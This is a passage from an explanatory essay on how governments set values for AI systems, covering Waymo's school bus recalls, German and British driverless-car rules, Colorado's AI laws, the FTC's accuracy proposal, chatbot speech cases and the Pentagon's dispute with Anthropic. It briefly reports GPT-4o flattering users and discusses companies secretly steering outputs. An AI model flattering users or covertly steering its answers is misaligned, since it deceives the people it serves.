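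Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, doubts this account. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he objects that many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or slowed. A bus with its door open isn't about to move, so a car has no reason to clear its path.

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and said it believed they now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, recorded five more violations that month after Waymo had reported the fix. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025,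 *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had not stopped driving during those hours, and it refused to.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. That month the district lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the district had counted 24.

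One of these, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A better ranking of priorities in the software would not have stopped the Waymo car from passing the bus, because the error was in the assistant's answer.

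It is hard to say whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 for every 100 cars, with a rate of roughly 1% for human drivers. But a taxi works all day, while most private cars sit parked. If each Waymo car drove ten times as far as a private one, the rates per mile would be nearly equal. Koopman's point about repeat offences is harder to answer. The same software drives all of Waymo's cars, so in a sense one driver committed all 24 violations, whereas the district reported that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second.

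Besides its trouble with school buses, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the school bus recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many violations that is. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo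 pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If so, the later changes may have worked where the recall did not. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion, more than a year after it opened its first investigation.

### Germany's ranking of harms

American officials mostly applied existing traffic law to self-driving cars, while Germany's legislature wrote new rules about what a car should protect when it can't protect everything.

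In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and representatives of the car industry. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. The rules put human life before animals and property. If a crash is unavoidable, the software may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be acceptable, but the commission refused to let a car sacrifice uninvolved people to save others. It doubted that anyone could write a satisfactory formula for true dilemmas, because they depend too much on the circumstances.

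These rules follow a German legal tradition. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been using the innocent passengers merely as a means to save other people.

Parliament put the core of the rules into the road traffic law in 2021, effective that July. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. If the brakes fail and the car can hit either a parked van or a pedestrian, it must hit the van. If it can avoid an old man or a schoolgirl but not both, it may not choose to save her because she is young. The statute has no express rule on whether a car may hit one person to avoid five.

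Crashes like these are very rare, and a car has little time to estimate anyone's age. Engineers more often have to distribute small risks, such as when they decide how much room a car should give a cyclist if moving further away would bring it closer to an oncoming lorry. The ranking doesn't help much there, since either choice puts lives at risk.

Another clause of the same statute, which probably matters more from day to day, covers cars that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Such a car must put itself into a state of minimal risk, which normally means stopping somewhere safe with its hazard lights on. It can then propose a manoeuvre for a human supervisor to approve or reject. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way round crosses a solid line, a person has to approve the crossing. This also answers the question Tesla raised, because the software may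 not decide by itself that a rule is too strict. But the supervisor needs to judge the situation correctly, which the assistant in Michigan failed to do.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Parliament set a general standard in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and left the detail to the transport secretary, who must write a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version before ministers can authorise any vehicle under the Act. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so Parliament has more control over the first set of value judgements than over changes to it.

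The "careful and competent" standard settled an earlier disagreement over how safe self-driving cars should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about how much. The average driver is the easiest of the three to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A much higher standard might keep the cars off the road for years while people went on causing crashes.

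A good average safety record can also hide a particular weakness. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), cites Waymo's own research covering 56.7 million miles, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Waymo's cars could be that much safer overall and still be bad at stopping for school buses. Koopman would therefore apply the careful and competent standard to each situation separately. That seems right for stopped school buses, which are common and easy to recognise. But applying the standard to every rare event could keep a car off the road that would save many lives in other situations.

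The department's draft contains ten principles, mostly about behaviour such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and taking special care around children and disabled people. The first is that cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, so a rolling stop in Britain would violate it. The tenth is that when developers use data from human drivers, the data should represent sober, attentive people who "follow traffic rules". A car that learned from ordinary drivers could pick up the rolling stop without anyone programming it. The Act is slightly less strict, because it counts a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing an infraction is acceptably low.

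Under the sixth principle, cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Cars that saved many passengers but killed more cyclists might violate it even if total deaths fell. The principle covers how ordinary driving spreads risk, which affects far more people than the German statute's ban on ranking individuals in a crash. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate".

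Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined, partly because early fleets will drive too little to prove anything. A rough calculation supports that reason. Britain has about one road death for every 200 million miles driven. A fleet with the same death rate would have a chance of about e^(−m/200) of covering m million miles without a death, which falls to 5% at 600 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before officials could be fairly confident that it was safer. Officials could learn sooner from injuries, which are more common, but they would still get the figures after the decision to allow the cars.

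Progress has been slow, and Britain will have spent about three years turning the Act's standard into something an examiner can test. The Act became law in May 2024. Ministers asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and published the draft on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects the whole system to be working in the second half of that year.

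### From driving to conversation

Officials can enforce clear rules about what AI systems say even though there is no agreed measure of harm from speech comparable to a crash statistic. Tesla knew of no injuries from the rolling stop, and Waymo reported no collisions with children at the buses, but both companies had to change their software because their cars broke clear rules. Similarly, New York's attorney general could count how often a chatbot tells a child that it has feelings, without first proving that the words do harm.

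The missing statistic matters more when legislators want to know whether a rule does more good than harm. Researchers can estimate the extra deaths if a strict standard keeps safer cars off the road, but it isn't obvious what they should count if a strict standard makes chatbots colder. Suicides are countable, but they are rare and have many causes. Lost friendships and dependence are more common, but people disagree about when a friendship with a machine is a harm.

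Conversations are also harder to observe than driving. Austin's school district learned about the violations from its own cameras, but a chatbot company holds the records of what its product tells a fifteen-year-old. Outsiders can send test messages, though a ten-minute test may not reproduce three months of evening conversations. Mandatory reports of serious incidents, like those that carmakers file, would help. California's annual reports on suicide prevention are a modest start.

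Companies can update a chatbot as easily as a car, but most disputed chatbot behaviour resembles Waymo's problem more than Tesla's. Tesla's engineers could switch off the rolling stop because it was a distinct feature with seven written conditions. A chatbot's warmth comes from training that also shapes its tact, honesty and response to distress, so changing one can disturb the others, as happened with Waymo's new prediction method. A regulator that orders such a change should therefore retest the product, including behaviour it didn't ask the company to change.

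Britain's method might work for parts of conversation. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. A regulator could ask experienced school counsellors to grade a chatbot's replies to a suicidal teenager. The counsellors would be less useful when the teenager asks whether the chatbot cares about her, because a good counsellor would say yes and mean it, which doesn't settle whether a machine may say the same.

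Germany's two main ideas about self-driving cars transfer badly to chatbots. The first is that a car should ignore the age of the person in front of it, but a chatbot should usually take age into account. The second is that a car can pull over when its system is uncertain, which is nearly always safer than driving on. Stopping is less reliably safe for a chatbot. It can safely decline romantic roleplay with a minor, but if it stops replying when a girl says she wants to die, it may leave her in more danger.

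## What happens when authorities disagree about what an AI should say?

A language model sold across the United States may be subject to several sets of rules at once, and these can conflict. The longest-running conflict is over discrimination. In 2024, Colorado's legislature decided that developers should take care to keep their systems from producing discriminatory results. Federal officials object that altering outputs for this purpose may make them less truthful, and they have threatened to treat undisclosed alterations as deceiving customers.

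### Colorado's two statutes

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it mainly required developers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this to include both unequal treatment, such as marking women down for being women, and unequal results, which lawyers call disparate impact. Software can produce unequal results without anyone intending it, for example by marking down gaps in employment and so rejecting more mothers.

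The companies that used such systems also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had reservations about the law. Legislators couldn't agree on how to amend it, but they postponed it from February to 30 June 2026.

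On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech and other constitutional rights. In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI said that Colorado wanted to embed "the State's preferred views" in AI systems. Two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the case with its own complaint, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported. The Act had exempted AI used to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so its opponents could argue that Colorado banned only some discrimination.

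Colorado offered little resistance. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. On 27 April, a magistrate judge ordered that nobody would face penalties for violations until at least two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a law repealing and replacing the Act, which Colorado had never enforced in the nearly two years since its signing.

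The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. Most of what remains is a duty to inform. A developer must tell its business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data went into it, and when they shouldn't use it. An employer or lender must give notice that it uses such a system and, if it turns somebody down, explain within 30 days what part the system played. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

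The new statute confirms that a rejected job applicant can sue both the employer and the developer under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide the blame between them. A developer is liable only if the customer used the system as the developer intended or advertised. The developer can't use a contract to make the customer pay for the developer's own faults. The statute doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots as long as nobody intends or markets them for decisions such as hiring and their terms of use forbid it.

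Colorado no longer requires developers to prevent unequal results, but it still lets people sue over them. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to enforce the new duties in the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

The details were still unsettled this autumn. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules by the day it takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to 11 August and the public hearing to 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a year's delay after the final rules on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The department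 had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that promise would not bind it later. The xAI suit was still pending in May, when Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the suit could delay the new law too. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the law's effective date in *A view from DC*.

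### What an altered output looks like

Suppose an employer in Denver has 200 applicants, half of them women, and asks an AI system which 60 to interview. The system chooses the 60 it rates most likely to succeed, and they are 40 men and 20 women. Women's chance of an interview is therefore half of men's, and American employment lawyers traditionally treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. If seven of the men's places went to women, there would be 33 men and 27 women, a ratio of about 82%.

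If the system gave those seven men a 62% chance of success and the seven women 58%, the employer would expect about a quarter of one fewer successful candidate after the change (7 × 0.04). Seven men would also lose an interview because of their sex. These are serious objections to altering the output. Since 1991, federal law has banned employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so a developer would be more likely to remove the input that caused the gap, such as breaks in employment.

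But the system probably learned what success means from managers' past ratings. If those managers underrated women by five percentage points, the seven women really had a 63% chance of success, and the change makes the list slightly better. The altered list then predicts who would do the job well more accurately, though it predicts what managers would have written less accurately. Nobody can tell from the software alone whether the managers underrated women.

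The trade-off is different when somebody asks a chatbot a factual question. A user who asks what proportion of firefighters are women wants the figure, and a developer that inflates it to encourage girls misleads her. Much of the disagreement comes from applying one principle both to decisions about people, which Colorado's statutes cover, and to statements of fact, where the federal complaint is most persuasive.

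### Truth and neutrality in federal purchasing

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse soldiers in 1943 German uniforms. Google had tried to correct the tendency of image models to draw mostly white people, but the correction also affected requests where it made no historical sense. The company suspended the feature. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cited a model that produced similar images as an example of what the government should not buy.

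The order sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies purchase. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

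An agency buying a model needs something more definite to put in a contract. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, supplied it in a memo from the White House budget office known as M-26-04. Every vendor must hand over its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For a more sensitive use, such as a chatbot that talks to the public, an agency can ask for much more:

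- the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, especially on disputed subjects
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- the results of tests for political bias, for example with pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics
- any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of another government

The last item covers American states as well as foreign countries. The memo doesn't forbid a developer from adjusting its model for Colorado, but the developer would have to disclose the adjustment to a federal agency that asked. Under the memo, agencies should also make meeting the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

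These demands are fairly light. Most large developers already publish much of the basic paperwork, and under the memo, agencies should avoid asking for sensitive technical data where they can. Unlike the Chinese test, M-26-04 has no pass mark. It also has no official list of neutral answers, so each agency must judge whether an answer about a subject like the causes of the gender pay gap is objective or dogmatic. Two officials could easily disagree, and a cautious vendor might train its model to say as little as possible about the subject.

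The memo doesn't apply to national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, which gives officials a reason to review how it has worked. A government may reasonably choose what its own staff use, just as a school may choose its textbooks. It has a weaker claim to choose what chatbots tell everyone else, but federal officials next attempted something closer to that.

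### The argument that steering is deception

Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws. Congress had passed no general law overriding those laws, so the president's staff had to look for grounds for preemption in existing statutes. The order also instructed the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain when the ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires changes to "truthful outputs", as Tech Policy Press reports.

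The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commission announced on 1 July as a proposal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out most of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices.
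2. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows.
3. Reasonable consumers therefore expect accuracy.
4. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal misleads them. The law firm Spencer Fane lists the commission's examples, which include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.
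5. A company that does this to obey a state law still deceives its customers.
6. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it to that extent.

The commission's proposal targets deliberate choices that a company hides. Language models sometimes invent facts, and the proposal doesn't treat these errors as deceptive in themselves if they come from the limits of the technology. A company may still break the law by understating how often they happen.

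A company can also avoid the problem by disclosing what it does. According to the commission's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), truthful statements about a model's aims are acceptable if they make clear that the company puts other goals ahead of the ones users would expect. A sentence deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

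This theory could apply to conduct that has little to do with politics. In 2025, GPT-4o flattered users who hadn't asked for flattery. If a company knowingly trained its system to do this to keep people typing, it would be steering the system towards a hidden goal, and the harm to a fifteen-year-old might be easier to prove than the harm from a cautious answer about politics. However, Spencer Fane's examples are all political or social, which suggests that the commission would look at those subjects first.

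The commission had not finalized the proposal by the end of August and does not appear to have adopted it since. Even a final version would only be guidance, and the law firm BCLP says policy statements are normally the least binding kind. Another firm, Steptoe, still suggested that companies check whether their records show which goals compete with accuracy and whether their disclosures explain when another goal comes first.

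### Objections to the commission's theory

Much of the criticism concerns the word "accurate". *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the technology law firm ZwillGen, argues that the commission misunderstands both the word and how developers build AI systems. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) say that no stage of building a model is purely factual. Someone has to choose which texts to train on, which answers to reward and how long an answer should be, so there is no earlier, neutral model for a developer to distort. A model fresh from pretraining would confidently repeat common errors.

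The commission could reply that it doesn't need a perfectly neutral model, because deception law compares what a company does with what it led people to expect. That comparison works well for a blatant case like the firefighters, but it is harder to apply to the interview list, where the developer and the employer may both believe the adjusted version is more accurate.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". The disclosure route partly answers this objection, since a company that is open about its aims can keep them. But officials must form their own view of the accurate answer before they can accuse a company of steering away from it. They would also choose which companies to investigate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other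 organisations asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) noted some common ground, since states also police deceptive claims about products.

Preemption is the weakest step. A company can usually obey a state law that makes it alter an output and also tell its customers that it has done so. The two laws would conflict directly only if the state required secrecy, and Colorado requires nearly the opposite. Under its law, developers must describe a system's purpose and limits to every employer that uses it for hiring, so they could describe any fairness adjustment in the same document. New York's ban on chatbots giving children personal opinions also allows disclosure. A chatbot could tell a child that the company doesn't let it pick a favourite song for anyone under 18.

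The commission's supporters can also argue that courts sometimes set aside a state law that obstructs a federal law's purpose without contradicting it. Arnold & Porter suggest that the commission might say Colorado's law makes hidden steering more likely, because developers who fear lawsuits will make changes that are hard to explain to customers. Companies probably do behave this way to some extent. But Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, which puts the same pressure on anyone who sells hiring software. President Trump told agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue. It would be odd if an old consumer statute prevented Colorado from creating the same incentive as Congress.

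Courts would also be unlikely to simply accept the commission's position. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration, which had declared in the preface to a regulation that federal law overrode state lawsuits over drug labels. A policy statement carries less legal weight than a regulation. For now, the commission's statement may mainly give companies an argument for challenging state laws in court.

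The commission has not issued a final statement, so it has not officially replied to the public comments. Arnold & Porter expected the commission to say that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution doesn't protect, and that it has no interest in a company's editorial judgement. Whether a judge accepted that argument would depend partly on whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

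### When is a chatbot's answer speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what either level of government can demand. If a law dictates what somebody may say because of its content, a court will usually strike it down unless the government proves that it has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary. Product safety rules face a far easier test. New York, for example, can require brakes on a bicycle without proving either of those things. Much therefore depends on whether a chatbot's statement, such as "I care about you", is more like protected speech or more like a product feature.

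The Supreme Court's closest guidance is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and ranks posts by its standards, and that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its idea of ideological balance. The majority did not decide whether an algorithm that merely responds to what users do is also expressive. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses anything when it leaves the choice to an AI.

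Chatbots have features of both. OpenAI's behaviour specification contains many editorial decisions, such as when a model should volunteer an opinion, and a law that rewrote those decisions would look like censorship of the company. But nobody at OpenAI chose the words that the fifteen-year-old reads. A company that claims those words as its own speech may also find it harder to deny responsibility for them if someone sues.

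In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The case was brought by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. The company argued that the output was protected. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, though she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

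Judges have been quicker to protect political deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material, in a case brought by a man who makes parody videos. Because he was using AI as a tool for his own speech, it was easier to see whose speech the law restricted.

Minnesota banned technology that turns photographs of clothed people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued in July 2026 on free-speech grounds. On 4 September, a judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he refused mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and filed its emergency request three days before it took effect. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't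 Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The company has appealed. The ruling lets Minnesota enforce its ban for now but largely leaves open whether AI images are speech.

New York's ban on simulated friendship could be harder to defend than a ban on fake nudes. A challenger could cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the justices weren't persuaded that the games caused real harm. New York could answer that a chatbot, unlike a game, can use what a lonely girl said yesterday to keep her talking. It could also cite the Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The clause that stops a chatbot from naming its favourite song would be the hardest to defend, and the clauses about suicide and secrecy would be the easiest.

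These limits apply to federal officials as well. xAI told a court that Colorado was imposing official opinions on its software, and another developer could make the same argument against an FTC lawsuit over "equity" goals. Laws that only require disclosure are safer because courts are more willing to let governments demand plain facts about a product. In March 2026, a federal court in California refused xAI's request to suspend a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, PPC Land reports. A rule that a company must say when it adjusts answers for fairness might survive on similar grounds, but it probably would not if the company had to call the adjustment a "distortion".

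### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Governments can also object to a rule that a developer made for itself. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence of events from the later court opinion.

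The government's position has some force. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic. If suppliers could decide which lawful orders their products would carry out, private companies could veto military policy, even in the middle of a war.

But "any lawful use" settles the value question only if the law does, and the law sets few limits here. Congress has passed no general ban on weapons that choose their own human targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could use millions of those records to work out where each person goes. A contract that permits anything lawful therefore leaves much of the decision to the department that wants to use the system. The secretary has some democratic mandate, but legislators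 have never voted on how he may use that mandate.

The Pentagon's designation restricted what the department's other contractors could use in their work for it, and gave an American company a label usually associated with foreign sabotage. This went beyond refusing to sign a contract, which hardly anyone disputes a buyer can do when it dislikes a supplier's terms.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

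Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also says the decision conflicts with a ruling by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern separate designations. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

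If Anthropic wins, the case will establish that the government can't punish a developer in this way for keeping its own limits. The Pentagon could still buy a model from a company without such limits. Until Congress votes on the question, the department's directive and its suppliers' contracts would determine whether an AI may choose whom to kill.

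## Do the rulings have the public behind them?

New York's ban on simulated friendship for children has a democratic mandate, because New Yorkers elected the legislators who voted for it and the governor who signed it. But a mandate is different from responsiveness, which is the degree to which decisions follow what the public wants and change when public opinion does. The legislators' vote doesn't show that New Yorkers want a chatbot to forget a child's peanut allergy overnight, and many would probably say they don't.

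An electoral mandate and responsiveness to the public don't always go together. OpenAI isn't elected, but it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days after users complained. China's internet regulators don't face competitive elections, yet they dropped a disputed rule about human staff taking over private conversations. The US Congress has a stronger mandate than either but has passed no general law on AI, although most Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules.

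### The case for an equal say

People who agree on every fact about companion chatbots may still disagree about whether a comforting falsehood wrongs a child. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting is a respectful way to settle such disputes because it gives each person's view equal weight. If a panel of ethicists decided instead, everyone else would have to live with a moral judgement that they had no part in making and that the panel couldn't prove.

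*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines how far this argument supports public control of AI. They call the alternative, control by experts, "epistocratic", meaning rule by those who know. They think the most promising objection to expert control is that it may be coercive. For example, if experts build their own values into a shopping assistant and it refuses to buy meat, they may be forcing those values on its users. A defender of democracy has to show that this is coercion, that it is unjustified, that a public vote would justify it, and that experts have no other way to avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims.

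The assistant doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher. This makes a company's own rules easier to defend than a legislature's. If one app won't tell the fifteen-year-old that it cares about her, she can install another, but New York's statute covers nearly every chatbot available to her. Because an official ruling removes alternatives, it needs a better justification than one developer's policy. New York's law also restricts the conversations of people under 18, who can't vote and depend on parents and legislators to speak for them.

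Holding a vote isn't enough to justify a ruling either, because somebody has to choose the voting rules first, and people may reasonably reject those too. If the public decides only what nearly everyone accepts, it may decide very little. Most people agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide, but that doesn't settle how it should talk to a lonely girl.

Experts who are unsure what is right can score an action under each moral view and weight the scores by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose a panel thinks it 70% likely that "I care about you" is a harmless kindness, worth 1 point, and 30% likely that it is a serious wrong, worth −5. The total is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the panel forbids the sentence, even though it thinks the sentence is probably harmless. If the panel scored the wrong at −2 instead, the total would be 0.1 and it would allow the sentence. The experts choose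 these numbers, and the public could reasonably choose others.

Abiri suggests that people also need to recognise who wrote a rule, understand the reasons for it and have a credible way to challenge it. New York's law does well on authorship but less well on reasons, because its sponsors said little in defence of particular clauses. Legislators also removed the provision that would have let injured individuals sue.

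### When majorities are wrong

Some people defend democracy by arguing that crowds judge well. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, applies to voters who judge independently and have the same chance of picking the right one of two options. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 will be right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 will almost always be wrong.

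Real voters watch the same news and copy one another, so a million votes may reflect far fewer independent judgements. The theorem also applies to experts, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. If eleven experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority decision would be right about 92% of the time. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, so people who defend voting because nobody knows whether moral questions have one cannot easily rely on it.

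Majorities hold some views that few AI developers would want to build into a product. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. About 30% of adults worldwide think parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly, and in some countries most adults do. A model that reflected local opinion would therefore help people bribe officials in some countries and physically punish their children in others.

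Kazeev and Phan would instead train every model to solve the user's problem competently, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They answer the objection that nobody voted for these limits by arguing that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms. They also argue that the usual alternative, training a model on human ratings, isn't very democratic, because the model reflects whichever raters the company hired.

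Their limits would settle part of the fifteen-year-old's case. They treat honesty as a constraint that no benefit can outweigh, so a chatbot couldn't tell her that it cared if its own internal estimates indicated that it didn't, even to comfort her. But they leave room for public disagreement where no outside test shows which side is right and neither side breaches the limits. That seems to be true of how much warmth a chatbot should show without lying, and of whether children should have simulated friends at all.

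The objection to majorities is stronger against training a model on raw opinion than against passing a statute, because legislators have to debate a bill, courts can protect minorities from it, and voters can replace the people who passed it. An expert panel can also be wrong, and may be harder to remove. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research came from roughly such a mixture.

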